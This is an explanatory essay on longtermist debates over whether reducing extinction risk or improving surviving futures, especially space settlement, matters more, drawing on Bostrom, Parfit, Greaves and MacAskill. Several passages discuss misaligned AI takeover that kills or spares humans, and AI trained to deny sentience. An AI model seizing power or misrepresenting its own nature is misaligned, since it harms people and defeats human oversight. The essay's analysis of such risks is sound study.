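# Human extinction and irreversible mistakes in space: how researchers weigh one against the other

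## The two dangers and how they are defined

Longtermism is the view that the effects of present decisions on the very long-term future matter greatly, and in its strongest versions matter most. Longtermists disagree about what most endangers that future. Some fear above all that everyone will die, for instance in an engineered pandemic. Others fear at least as much that humanity will survive but settle space in a harmful way that nobody can undo. This disagreement affects whether one more researcher or one more million dollars goes to lowering the chance that everyone dies or to improving what humanity does in space if it survives.

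Tremlett (2025), in *Announcing: Existential Choices Debate Week*, asked users of the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where people discuss how to do the most good with limited time and money, to vote on a version of this choice. The statement was that work on "reducing the chance of our extinction" is better, on the margin, than work on "increasing the value of futures where we survive". "On the margin" refers to the next talented person or funder with no prior preference. "Our" refers to intelligent life that originated on Earth, because Tremlett expected most of the future's value to lie in worlds where digital minds, conscious beings that run on computers, flourish. Tremlett did not count preventing extinction as a way of increasing the future's value, because otherwise someone who thought it was the best way to do so would have had to vote neutral.

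Dan Keys objected in the comments that both goals might call for the same work. Avoiding serious car crashes helps people survive and improves their quality of life afterwards, and preventing an AI takeover might be similar. Tremlett kept the statement and suggested that voters ask where most of the value of such work comes from, then agree if it comes from avoiding extinction and disagree if it comes from something else, such as more democratic control of the future.

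### Human extinction and total extinction

Human extinction means that the number of humans and their descendants, including uploaded minds (human minds copied into computers), falls to zero. Total extinction means that all intelligent life originating on Earth ends, including AI. Humans could die out without total extinction. For example, an AI system might kill everyone and then build its own civilisation, or another animal lineage might evolve high intelligence long after humans are gone. Tremlett's statement concerned total extinction, so someone whose chief aim is to stop AI from killing every human could still vote for improving the future.

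The choice of definition can greatly change the estimated risk. *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), a written discussion held during the debate week, includes several estimates for this century. Fin Moorhouse, a researcher at Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, put total extinction well below 1%. Moorhouse found it hard to picture an AI catastrophe that left no AI behind. William MacAskill, a moral philosopher also at Forethought, preferred to ask about a point of no return, where an event kills all humans and most other mammals, no species capable of technology ever evolves again, and all life dies off within a billion years or so. MacAskill gave this a 1–5% chance. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a global moratorium on advanced AI, put the risk of extinction at about 90% without one. Colbourn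 doubted that AI successors would count as life or matter morally, so on this view an AI that destroyed the biosphere would cause extinction even if it kept running.

Part of this gap is factual, since Colbourn expects superintelligent AI to destroy the biosphere by default. But someone who shared all of Colbourn's expectations and counted the surviving AI as intelligent life would reach a figure much nearer to Moorhouse's. Tremlett leaned towards a middle position, that a world of conscious AI systems living good lives would not count as extinction, but a world with only non-conscious AI would.

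### Existential catastrophe

Researchers also worry about disasters that kill nobody, or that kill many people but not everyone. An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys nearly all of the long-term future's potential value, whether or not anyone dies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the related term "existential risk" in 2002. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, a forum post, quotes his original wording, which covers the annihilation of Earth-originating intelligent life and any outcome that would "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

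The philosopher Toby Ord warned in *The Precipice* (2020) that humanity lacks the maturity and foresight to avoid mistakes from which it could never recover. He defines existential risks as those that threaten "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", with extinction as the most obvious way to lose it. In a passage that *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes, he extends "humanity" to any new kinds of moral agents that people give rise to.

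*Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) tried to define the term precisely. Equating it with the extinction of *Homo sapiens* does not work. Humanity will eventually die out whatever it does, if only because of the heat death of the universe, so the catastrophe must lie in dying out too early. Extinction would also not be a disaster, from an impartial point of view, if successors with the same intelligence and capacity for experience took our place. And some outcomes that do not involve extinction seem about as bad, such as a permanent worldwide dictatorship under which most people live badly.

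Greaves therefore turned to expected value, which is the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. An event C is an existential catastrophe if it takes away a large enough share of what immediate, painless extinction (X) would take away:

E(V) − E_C(V) > α × [E(V) − E_X(V)]

E(V) is the expected value of the future before the event, E_C(V) and E_X(V) are the expected values if C or X happens, and α is the threshold. Greaves thought 90% was a possible threshold and 50% was also reasonable. Suppose the future has an 80% chance of being worth 100 units and a 20% chance of being worth nothing, for an expected value of 80. Extinction would lose all 80 units. Suppose a bad division of space cuts the good outcome from 100 units to 40. The expected value falls to 32, a loss of 48, which is 60% of what extinction would lose. This is an existential catastrophe if the threshold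 is 50%, but not if it is 90%.

The definition also has to place a catastrophe at the right time. Greaves imagined a dictatorship that secretly makes itself permanent while its subjects still hope to overthrow it. If E_C(V) meant the expected value given the news that C has happened, the day the subjects learned the truth would itself count as a catastrophe. Greaves preferred to define E_C(V) by what C would cause, which puts the catastrophe on the day the dictatorship takes hold. By the same reasoning, a catastrophe in space could happen on the day a fleet of spacecraft departs, long before anyone recognises the mistake. The approach depends on premature extinction being enormously bad, which Greaves noted some moral views deny.

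In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Guive Assadi called human extinction "neither necessary nor sufficient" for existential catastrophe. One of their examples is an AI that takes power, creates a future of almost no value, and conserves humans the way humans conserve giant pandas. The table applies the definitions to this case and two others.

| Event | Human extinction? | Total extinction? | Existential catastrophe? |
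|---|---|---|---|
| A pandemic kills all humans | Yes | Only if no self-sufficient AI exists and no comparable intelligence evolves again | Yes, unless successors of similar worth arise |
| AI takes over and spares some humans | No | No | Yes, if the future under AI has little value |
| AI takes over and kills all humans | Yes | No, if AI counts as intelligent life | Yes, unless the AI, or beings it creates, live well in large numbers |

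The middle row may be the more common kind of takeover. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who commented on Tremlett's announcement, guessed that a takeover by misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with human interests) would have about a one-in-three chance of killing practically all humans within 100 years. By that estimate, classifying AI takeover simply as extinction ignores the roughly two-in-three chance that it would not kill practically all humans in that time.

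### Four kinds of irreversible mistake in space

An irreversible mistake in space is a decision about settling or dividing space that makes the future much worse and that later people cannot correct. The stakes are large because space contains so much energy and matter. Earth intercepts about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, and MacAskill and Moorhouse note in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that humans produce energy equal to roughly 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Capturing the Sun's whole output would yield about 20 trillion times as much energy as people produce today. A galaxy like ours has on the order of 100 billion stars, and MacAskill and Moorhouse count about 10 billion galaxies within reach, which makes 10²¹ stars. In the symposium, MacAskill used 10²². Reaching these galaxies could take relatively little energy, since the minimum needed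 to accelerate 10 billion one-kilogram probes to 99% of the speed of light is less than the Sun gives off in a minute.

One mistake would be to send out the first probes with bad values. Engineers have long imagined spacecraft, called von Neumann probes, that would build copies of themselves from the material they find, so that a few launches could settle a galaxy. Zach Stein-Perlman, another commenter on Tremlett's announcement, expected almost all the resources our successors ever use to come through such probes. He thought it mattered most whether anyone launches them and what they will fill the universe with. A slave-owning society that launched probes would have spread slavery to other star systems, and people alive today may hold moral views that are just as wrong. Correcting the mistake afterwards would be hard. A radio message sent ten years after a probe left at 99% of light speed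 would catch up with it only about a thousand years after launch, and would help only if the builders had designed the probe to obey.

Ownership could also go wrong if a brief lead in technology or wealth settles who holds most of the reachable universe. That could happen if whoever arrives first keeps what they reach, or if governments sell star systems to the richest bidders. MacAskill and Moorhouse offer Russia as a precedent. In the mid-1500s Russia was a modest regional state. By 1900 it had expanded its territory fifty-fold, partly through better military technology, and it owes much of its present power to that land. A country or company that led in space would not have to conquer anyone. MacAskill, in *How to make the future better*, suggested that unclaimed resources within the solar system could provide a billion times as much energy as the sunlight that falls on Earth, enough to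 outgrow every rival. Countries already start from unequal positions. In a November 2026 podcast from Forethought's *ForeWord*, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discussed why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of global launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying.

A civilisation with that much energy could run digital minds in enormous numbers, and might treat them badly. Nobody knows which computer systems, if any, could have experiences. Companies have a commercial reason to train AI systems to deny being sentient or to express a preference for servitude, whatever the truth is. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the possible result to factory-farmed chickens, which breeders select for fast growth and farmers create in vast numbers. They also see a danger in giving AI systems political rights. If each system had one vote, most political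 power would go to whichever systems copied themselves fastest.

The last kind of mistake is releasing something that nobody can recall. In *Becoming the gardeners of the galaxy*, Fitzgerald proposes sending uncrewed probes to lifeless planets to release engineered microbes, which would produce oxygen and soil over aeons. The technology does not yet exist, but Fitzgerald regards the project as a duty to life. Once the microbes were growing, however, their designers could not control how they evolved, and the result might include animals that suffer as wild animals on Earth do. Self-replicating machines raise a similar problem, because a flaw in the first machine would pass to its copies.

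Only some of these mistakes would be existential catastrophes. A division of space that wasted a tenth of the future's value would fall below both thresholds Greaves considered for such a catastrophe, though it would still waste the equivalent of 10²⁰ stars.

### Why settlement might come within decades

If settlement were thousands of years away, later generations would make these decisions, and money spent on them now would probably achieve little. The main reason to expect settlement sooner is a possible intelligence explosion, in which AI takes over research, including research on AI itself, and technological progress accelerates sharply.

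MacAskill and Moorhouse argue for this from growth rates. They estimated in March 2025 that the cost of running an AI model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, and that the computing power available to run models grows about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends would let the number of AI researchers grow 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4%. The growth in AI research barely affects the world's total while AI does a small share of it, but once AI matches the human contribution, which they thought fairly likely within a decade or two, the total grows almost as fast as AI research.

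MacAskill and Moorhouse asked how much research effort it would take to make a century's worth of technological progress in ten years. They estimate a 600-fold increase over the decade, because ideas get harder to find as a field advances and researchers working in parallel often duplicate one another's work. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year, or about 10 million-fold over the decade. Robots could then build factories that make more robots, and without human labour as a limit, industrial output might double every few years or even every few months. They expect off-world industry to follow, and think settling other star systems would be feasible soon after.

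The forecast is weakest for physical work. Research needs experiments and equipment as well as thought, and some experiments take a fixed amount of time. MacAskill and Moorhouse raised the required research effort tenfold to cover this and still judged a century of progress in a decade more likely than not. That allowance is a guess, and it matters more for space than for mathematics or software, because probes need mines, factories and launch sites. But the case for early settlement would hold even if progress were much slower than forecast. If AI only tripled the pace of progress, technology otherwise due a century from now would arrive in about 33 years.

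### The debate since 2003

The modern debate begins with Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003). Ord's *The Precipice* followed in 2020, and Greaves's survey of definitions in 2023. MacAskill and Moorhouse published *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* on 11 March 2025, just before the debate week of 17–23 March and its symposium. MacAskill's essay series *Better Futures* came out that August. *Beyond Existential Risk* appeared on 21 January 2026, and a companion post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Against Maxipok*, drew critical replies. Maxipok is Bostrom's rule of maximising the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Parrack and Davidson's podcast on space and AI came out on 10 November 2026.

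## The case for putting survival first

The argument for putting survival first began with war on Earth, well before anyone applied it to space. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and one that kills everyone. Parfit thought most people see the greatest difference between peace and the war that leaves 1% alive, but he believed the difference between leaving 1% alive and leaving nobody was "very much greater".

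If only the number of deaths matters, most people are right. About 8 billion people are alive today, so a war that killed 99% of them would kill 7.9 billion, and killing the rest would add only 80 million deaths. Parfit's ranking depends on also counting everyone who might live later. Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. Parfit compared this possible history to a day, of which only a fraction of a second has passed. On that scale, 5,000 years out of a billion is about 0.4 seconds.

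Parfit's ranking also depends on how likely the survivors are to rebuild. Suppose peace guarantees the long future and the surviving 1% have a probability r of recovering it. Killing the first 99% then destroys a share 1 − r of the future's expected value, and killing the last 1% destroys the remaining r. The deaths themselves add little to either loss compared with a billion years of history, so the ranking holds if r is above one half. Killing the last 1% does nine times as much harm as killing everyone else if r is 0.9, but less than half as much if r is 0.3.

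### Lives lost to delay and to extinction

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom applied this reasoning to the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, which contains roughly 10¹³ stars. He used an estimate that a planet-sized computer powered by one star could perform 10⁴² operations per second, and assumed that simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷ operations per second. Each star could then support 10²⁵ minds, and the supercluster 10³⁸. If each mind lives for a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster means 10³⁸ fewer lives. A century has about 3 billion seconds, so that is about 3 × 10²⁸ lives per second, which Bostrom rounds up to 10²⁹.

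Some readers will doubt that a person could exist in a computer, so Bostrom also made an estimate for biological humans alone. At 10 billion per star, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people, and each second of delay would mean more than 10 trillion fewer lives.

Bostrom concluded from these figures that reducing existential risk matters more than settling space quickly, although they seem to favour speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas people today could hasten or delay settlement by years or decades at most. Lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. If a settled civilisation would last a billion years, 1% of that is 10 million years. If it would last 10 billion years, the acceptable delay rises to 100 million. The number of people per star cancels out, so the acceptable delay is the same for simulated and biological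 populations. Later writers who cite Bostrom on "astronomical waste" usually mean the loss from extinction, though the phrase originally referred to the loss from delay.

Bostrom's argument explicitly assumes that value adds up across people, so that one happy life counts no less because many others exist, and that value doesn't shrink merely because it comes later. Both assumptions can be relaxed. Someone who also values diversity, which grows more slowly as the population rises, can still reach Bostrom's conclusion if a significant part of what they value adds up across people.

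The assumption that future lives would be worth living is less secure. Bostrom called it weak, in the sense of undemanding, because a civilisation able to settle the supercluster could probably also give its members at least minimally good lives. But a society with that ability might not use it, and could instead breed digital minds as farmers breed chickens. Bostrom's exchange rate compares safety with delay and doesn't account for differences between settled futures.

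### Bostrom's rule and its critics

Bostrom drew the rule "Minimize existential risk!" from these numbers and said it should be utilitarians' first, second, third and fourth priority. Maxipok is another version of this rule, and both cover other existential catastrophes as well as extinction.

In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi offered a case in which following maxipok does harm. Terrorists have acquired weapons that could kill everyone, and a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero. It would also entrench authoritarian control and reduce the value of civilisation by 5% at every later time. To separate the two effects, MacAskill and Assadi split the value of an action x, compared with doing nothing useful (b), into two parts:

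(P_x − P_b) × K_b + P_x × (K_x − K_b)

Suppose bioterrorism is the only existential risk, and the future has an expected value of 100 units if people avoid existential catastrophe. A world government would raise the probability of avoiding catastrophe from 99% to 100%, but it would also lower the value of that future to 95 units. The better chance of survival adds 0.01 × 100 = 1 unit and the worse future subtracts 1 × 5 = 5 units, for a net loss of 4. Maxipok, the rule of maximizing the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, still recommends the world government.

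Such cases would rarely arise if the value of nearly every possible future were either close to zero or close to some very high level. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy. Bostrom wrote that the concept of existential risk is more useful the more sharply likely futures divide into very good and very bad ones. He also suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best path over time. MacAskill and Assadi take this to mean that a society good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value would go on to achieve perhaps 90%.

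They doubted this. An immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded. Groups with different values might also divide space between them, and the future's total value could then fall anywhere between the extremes, depending on how much each group held.

Several commenters on *Against Maxipok* defended maxipok. One quoted Bostrom's description of it as at best "a rule of thumb or a prima facie suggestion". One case where a rule of thumb fails is only weak evidence against it. A critic would need to show that another rule usually leads to better choices, and the commenter thought MacAskill and Assadi had not shown this.

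Another commenter argued that dividing space could strengthen the case for survival. If thousands of groups each took a share, good and bad territories would average out, and nobody could do much to shift the average. The most useful thing to do now would be to help civilisation survive until the division. This argument is much weaker if only two or three powers divide space, because changing the values or share of one of them could shift the average a lot. Because the United States may soon have a lead in launch capacity, a division among a few powers seems at least as likely as one among thousands.

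### Extinction lasts, while most other effects fade

Bostrom compared survival with the speed of settlement. Michelle Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, offered a reason to rank survival above the quality of settlement too. An action can matter to the very distant future only if its effects last that long. Most effects fade, often within years and more reliably over centuries, and people who have tried to cause lasting change have often failed completely. Extinction is permanent by nature, so preventing it in the next decade seems to make a difference for as long as humanity's descendants could exist. Hutchinson also thinks that humanity could withstand shocks that killed the vast majority of people, which supports the high chance of recovery that Parfit's ranking depends on.

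In reply, Vasco Grilo argued that a permanent change need not bring a permanent benefit. Even if the European Union's ban on battery cages for hens lasts forever, a campaign for it might have brought only three to ten years of benefit, if a ban would have come later anyway. Similarly, saving humanity from one pandemic achieves little on a cosmic scale if another kills everyone a century later.

Ben Millwood argued that preventing extinction now has enormous long-term value only if the risk later falls to a very low level and stays there. The philosopher David Thorstad has challenged the assumption that it will. People who expect the risk to fall usually think space settlement will reduce it by spreading humanity's descendants too far apart for one disaster to reach them all. Millwood added that the same distances might protect ideas and social structures, so settlement could make bad institutions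 permanent as well as making people safe.

Hutchinson had doubts, because dictatorships have often ended when the dictator died, and advanced AI might make rulers immortal. On the other hand, new technology has often upset the balance of power, and AI might do so faster than ever. She thought it a mistake to treat a small chance of locking in values as zero, or to assume that preventing extinction is certain to have permanent effects. She leaned towards giving dangers other than extinction somewhat more priority than she had before.

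MacAskill replied to her by estimating a less than 1% chance of an event by 2100 that stops Earth-originating life from ever reaching the stars, and a more than 50% chance of one that meaningfully changes civilisation's long-term value. At exactly 1% and 50%, the second kind of event would matter more in total if it changed the future's value by more than 2% on average. MacAskill conceded that nobody can foresee whether many of these changes would be good or bad. That lowers the 50%, but he thought the comparison would still hold. A defender of survival would say it lowers the figure much further, because people have no reason to act on a change they cannot predict.

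AI makes the persistence argument harder to apply. MacAskill and Assadi noted that if only the end of civilisation has lasting effects, altruists should maximise the chance that a civilisation of human origin survives, a narrower aim than Bostrom's. Work on AI alignment would then lose its claim to priority, since an AI that killed every human could continue as such a civilisation. Many defenders of survival would object that the AI's civilisation might be worthless forever. But anyone who believes this accepts that an AI's goals could last forever, so extinction is not the only event with permanent effects.

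### Error correction and moral agreement

Extinction would end humanity's chance to correct its mistakes. This matters more if people today understand morality poorly. Parfit thought that non-religious ethics was the youngest and least advanced of the sciences, because many people had studied it systematically only since about 1960. It might therefore have the most progress still to make. If so, and if humanity survives, people a few centuries from now may understand far better than we do how to use a galaxy.

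Tremlett (2025), in *Discussion Thread*, reached a similar view by considering how opinions have changed. Visions of the future that seemed unobjectionable a century ago would probably seem bad today, so Tremlett felt uncomfortable shaping the future beyond making sure that it exists. Kenneth Diao called this self-defeating because, if people's judgement is so poor, the future may turn out badly and not be worth saving. Diao's objection is much weaker if later generations learn from their errors, though researchers dispute how often they would.

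Preventing extinction also appeals to people with very different values. Parfit named two groups who would accept his ranking. Classical utilitarians would do so because extinction would prevent a vast amount of possible happiness. Others see little value in a mere sum of happiness, but would accept the ranking because they care about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just worldwide community, and the highest achievements of each kind probably lie in the future. Tremlett thought that most moral frameworks recommend reducing extinction risk, and knew of no other way to shape the future that had such wide support.

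This kind of agreement has practical value. A commenter on *Against Maxipok* thought that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values to make permanent. Tyler John, an AI researcher and adviser to philanthropists, went further in Tremlett's symposium, offering what he called a cynical and oversimplified view that attempts to redirect the long-term future are power grabs by people with particular values. Unlike preventing a pandemic, promoting a particular way of dividing the stars may well take something from people with other values.

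But this agreement has limits. In the discussion thread, John Salter wrote that the far future looks bad on balance on its current course, so reducing extinction risk multiplies the harm. People who agree that extinction is bad can also still disagree about how it compares with a badly settled galaxy. And broad support makes each new contribution less necessary. Oscar D, a forum user who took part in the symposium, pointed out that a larger coalition makes survival work easier but also leaves less of it to do.

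### Whether anyone knows how to improve the future

Many participants in the 2025 debate favoured survival because they doubted that anyone knew how to improve the long-term future. David Manheim contributed a post titled *...but is increasing the value of futures tractable?* to the EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* (2025) on 19 March. A user named Buck thought that improving good futures was probably more important than preventing extinction but "much less tractable". Another user, Mjreard, accepted that raising the future from 98% to 99% of its possible value would be worth as much as raising it from zero to 1%, but still favoured survival because extinction was one of the very few events whose effects seemed likely to last.

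The practical difference is clearest for pandemics. People who want to prevent a fatal outbreak can work on biodefence today, and Pivotal, which runs research fellowships, announced a programme for this in 2026. It is less clear how to give superintelligent AI good values. Tremlett doubted that developers could do so, since an AI's written answers may not reveal its goals. Tremlett also knew of no uncontroversial values to add beyond those that basic attempts to control the system would already include.

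In Tremlett's symposium, MacAskill replied that ignorance about a new field is a reason to explore it. Ten years earlier, work on AI takeover and engineered pathogens had also seemed intractable, and he himself had been very sceptical about AI. Researchers then clarified the problems and founded organisations, and there are now dozens of places to work or donate. This shows that a field can become tractable, but both of his examples succeeded, and he did not say how many other fields had failed. It is also a stronger argument for funding research into how to improve the future than for moving most of the money there now. For a donor choosing a project today, pandemic prevention still has the advantage of known methods.

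### People alive today

Survival also matters to people who care little about the far future. Bostrom estimated that sudden extinction would cut an average of 40 years from each of about 6 billion lives. With 8 billion people, the loss would be 320 billion years of life, so lowering the risk by one percentage point would save 3.2 billion years in expectation, equivalent to 80 million lives. By this measure, Bostrom put extinction in the same broad range as poverty, hunger and disease. A person who cared only about people now alive would therefore treat it as one very important problem among several.

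For someone who cares only about people alive today, survival has a clear advantage over the quality of space settlement. A pandemic could kill these people, while they will never use most of the galaxies that a bad settlement might waste. Some of them might, however, live long enough to benefit from settlement. Bostrom thought it unreasonable to put the chance of the necessary breakthroughs below about 1%, given how often technological forecasts fail. But this possibility would also give people now alive a reason to want faster progress, since they would have to survive until settlement. They might then accept some extra risk of extinction to avoid dying of old age, which Bostrom's total utilitarian never would.

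Michael St Jules, an independent researcher who took part in the symposium, held a slightly different view and favoured improving the future over preventing extinction. He saw no benefit in creating happy people for their own sake but wanted life to go well for anyone who would exist. On this view, preventing extinction helps the billions who would otherwise die, whereas improving a surviving civilisation could help astronomically many.

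The lives at stake today might still persuade governments. US agencies value a statistical life at around $10 million when deciding how much to spend on reducing risks of death. MacAskill calculated that Americans should therefore be willing to pay over $1 trillion to lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills them all by 0.1 percentage points. For a population of about 340 million, the calculation gives $3.4 trillion. Tremlett objected that officials designed the $10 million figure for much smaller trade-offs, and MacAskill did not expect anyone to spend such amounts. But governments can recognize that preventing a lethal pandemic is worth a great deal of money without relying on a theory of the far future.

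### A civilisation that cannot correct itself

The error-correction argument fails if people survive but lose the power to correct mistakes. For example, a regime could take control of the solar system, use AI to enforce its constitution, and launch probes designed to ignore all later instructions. Later generations would then be unable to undo what the regime got wrong.

Defenders of Bostrom's rule reply that this, too, is an existential catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi agree in the case of a stable totalitarian regime that the world never escapes. One commenter on *Against Maxipok* suggested that most lock-ins that move civilisation away from the best outcomes would leave a future less than 10% as good as it could have been. They would therefore also count as existential catastrophes, and anyone following maxipok would already be trying to prevent them.

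An example with invented numbers illustrates the limits of this reply. Suppose a future without catastrophe is worth 100 units, and three projects cost the same.

| Project | Value lost if the event happens | Cut in its probability | Expected gain | Does the event count as an existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent extinction | 100 units | 0.1 percentage points | 0.10 units | Yes |
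| Prevent a permanent regime that keeps 5 units of value | 95 units | 0.2 percentage points | 0.19 units | Yes |
| Prevent a permanent regime that keeps 60 units of value | 40 units | 0.3 percentage points | 0.12 units | No, at a threshold of 50% or 90% |

Bostrom's rule favours preventing the worse regime, even though doing so saves no lives. The defenders' reply therefore preserves the rule but not the stronger claim that preventing extinction always comes first. The rule also assigns no value to preventing the milder regime, which would do more good than the extinction project. How often the rule misleads depends on how common such middling outcomes are, and the commenter's "most" was an intuition unsupported by any estimate. The commenter also conceded an exception that matters for space, in which the universe is split evenly between one civilisation that would use it well and another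 that would not.

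## The case for putting the quality of the future first

The argument for improving the futures in which people survive rests on how much better those futures could be. MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, supposes that humanity has more than an 80% chance of surviving this century, but that a surviving civilisation will achieve less than 10% of what it could. He describes both figures as close to his own views. If both are right, most of the value humanity could lose lies in futures where it survives.

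### The model of survival and flourishing

MacAskill and the economist Phil Trammell published a model of this comparison in August 2025, which MacAskill reposted in 2026 as *The Basic Case for Better Futures*. They define value as the difference that intelligent life from Earth makes to the universe, so total extinction has a value of zero. Longtermists believe that nearly all of an action's expected value comes after 2100, so MacAskill and Trammell ignore the part that comes before.

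Let S be the probability that nothing this century fixes the future at nearly zero value. Then:

E(future) = S × E(future | survival) + (1 − S) × E(future | no survival)

The last term is close to zero by definition. Civilisation could also survive this century and fail later, so let L be the probability that it goes on to last for something like a billion years. Almost all the possible value lies in that long period, and a civilisation that fails early adds very little. If F is the expected value of a future in which civilisation survives throughout, then:

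E(future) ≈ S × L × F

MacAskill and Trammell assume that nothing people do now will change L. It then multiplies the value of every option by the same amount, and dropping it leaves their ranking unchanged:

Value ≈ S × F

S stands for "Surviving" and F for "Flourishing". F is a fraction of the value of a best feasible future, meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of a person's probability distribution over how well things could go, so that only one future in 10,000 would be better. A future counts as nearly worthless if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero. Treating such futures as exactly worthless makes little difference. If S is 0.8 and F is 0.1, the expected value is 0.08, and the nearly worthless futures could add at most 0.2 × 0.001 = 0.0002 to it.

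The 0.1-point margin is there because of AI takeover. On many moral views, a future under a misaligned AI would have slight value, so a strict zero would place most current work on AI safety under F. The margin still classifies some outcomes oddly. A takeover that leaves the future worth 0.05% of the best feasible one counts as a failure to survive, while one that leaves it worth 0.5% counts as survival with a low F. Outcomes with vast amounts of suffering also lower F. The model assumes that F is positive overall, since otherwise raising S would do harm.

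### How much each problem costs

If S is 0.8 and F is 0.1, the expected value of the future is 0.08. Removing all the risk this century would raise S to 1 and the expected value to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Making every surviving future as good as the best feasible one would raise F to 1 and the expected value to 0.80, a gain of 0.72, or 36 times as much.

The general formula for this ratio is:

S(1 − F) / [(1 − S)F] = [S / (1 − S)] ÷ [F / (1 − F)]

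This ratio is the odds of S divided by the odds of F. In the example, the odds are 4 and 1/9, so the ratio is 36. The two problems are the same size if S and F are equal, and flourishing is the larger problem if S is higher.

| S | F | Gain from solving survival | Gain from solving flourishing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.175 | 0.325 | 1.9 |
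| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 361 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 9,801 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 2.25 |
| 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

MacAskill and Trammell thought any ratio from 1.9 to 9,801 was reasonable, and settled on roughly 100. The last two rows are for a reader who gives survival only a 20% chance. For that reader, more is still at stake in flourishing if F is 10%, but only by a factor of 2.25. If F is 50%, survival is the larger problem by a factor of four.

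The ratio of 36 comes from closing the same fraction of each gap, and the gap in F (90 percentage points) is much wider than the gap in S (20 points). The ratio falls to 8 if we instead compare a one-point increase in each, because an extra percentage point of F is worth 0.008 and an extra point of S is worth 0.001.

Neither ratio measures what a particular project would achieve. A project that raises S from 0.8 to 0.808 increases the value of the future by 1%, and so does one that raises F from 0.1 to 0.101. But if S is 0.8, even perfect work on survival can only multiply the value of the future by 1.25, the same gain as raising F from 0.1 to 0.125. This comparison leaves out how hard each gain would be to achieve. MacAskill and Trammell guessed that work on flourishing is less tractable than work on survival but more neglected, and that these differences roughly cancel out.

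Bentham's Bulldog (2026), a blogger who works at Forethought, uses a different example in *The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better*. The example assumes a 10% chance of extinction. If humanity survives, it has a 10% chance of a near-best future, and every other future is worth 1% as much. F is then about 11%. The risk of extinction lowers expected value by 0.011, and the shortfall in surviving futures lowers it by 0.80, about 74 times as much. Bentham's Bulldog calculates that lowering the chance of a near-best future by 1.9 percentage points would be as bad as the whole risk of extinction, but the numbers in the example give 1.2 points, which makes the case slightly stronger.

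### Which worlds need saving

Multiplying S by F can exaggerate the benefit of preventing a catastrophe, because the worlds that come close to catastrophe may be worse than average in other ways. MacAskill and Trammell illustrate this with two equally likely states of the world. In the well-run state, F is 19% and the risk of catastrophe is 2%. In the badly run state, F is 1% and the risk is 38%. The averages are 10% and 20%, as before, so removing all the risk seems to gain 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. The true gain is:

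0.5 × 0.02 × 0.19 + 0.5 × 0.38 × 0.01 = 0.0038

This is about a fifth of the simple estimate. In this example, 95% of possible catastrophes happen in the badly run state, where survival achieves little. A saved world therefore has an expected value of 1.9%, not 10%. Perfecting every surviving future would still gain about 0.70, so the ratio rises from 36 to about 185.

The correlation could also run the other way. Nobody knows how much ability the best possible algorithms could get from a given amount of computing power. If they could get a great deal, AI will become dangerous sooner and a takeover is more likely, but the same computing power could also support much more of whatever is valuable. Someone who prevents a takeover would therefore probably be saving an unusually promising world. MacAskill and Trammell found this argument weaker than their own but called the matter debatable.

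A commenter on MacAskill's forum post *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025) raised what he thought was a bigger problem, that competition between companies and countries makes AI more dangerous but has also driven much of human progress. A world under one authority might therefore be safer but worse. Swapping the numbers in the example, so that the dangerous state has an F of 19% and the safe state an F of 1%, makes the gain from removing all the risk 0.036, nearly twice the simple estimate.

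MacAskill replied that competition may not work as well after advanced AI, when scientific and economic progress will no longer set one society apart from another. He added that a well-run world would have dealt with the danger anyway, so a world where one person's work made the difference is probably doing badly. Even with the numbers swapped, flourishing is the larger problem by a factor of about 20. The correlation therefore matters less than whether F is as low as 10%.

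### A narrow target

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue in *No Easy Eutopia* that very few of the futures open to humanity are close to the best. They call a future a "eutopia" if it has at least 90% of the value of a best feasible future, and "mostly great" if it has at least 50%. They define these percentages using gambles, so a future has 50% of the value if getting it for certain would be exactly as good as a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction.

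By this measure, even a wonderful world might score very low. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people, all free and very happy, with no war and almost no suffering among animals or digital minds. Most people would choose this over a coin toss that might kill everyone. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that choosing the coin toss seems bizarre, but think a common-sense utopia could contain a serious moral error that nobody living there would notice.

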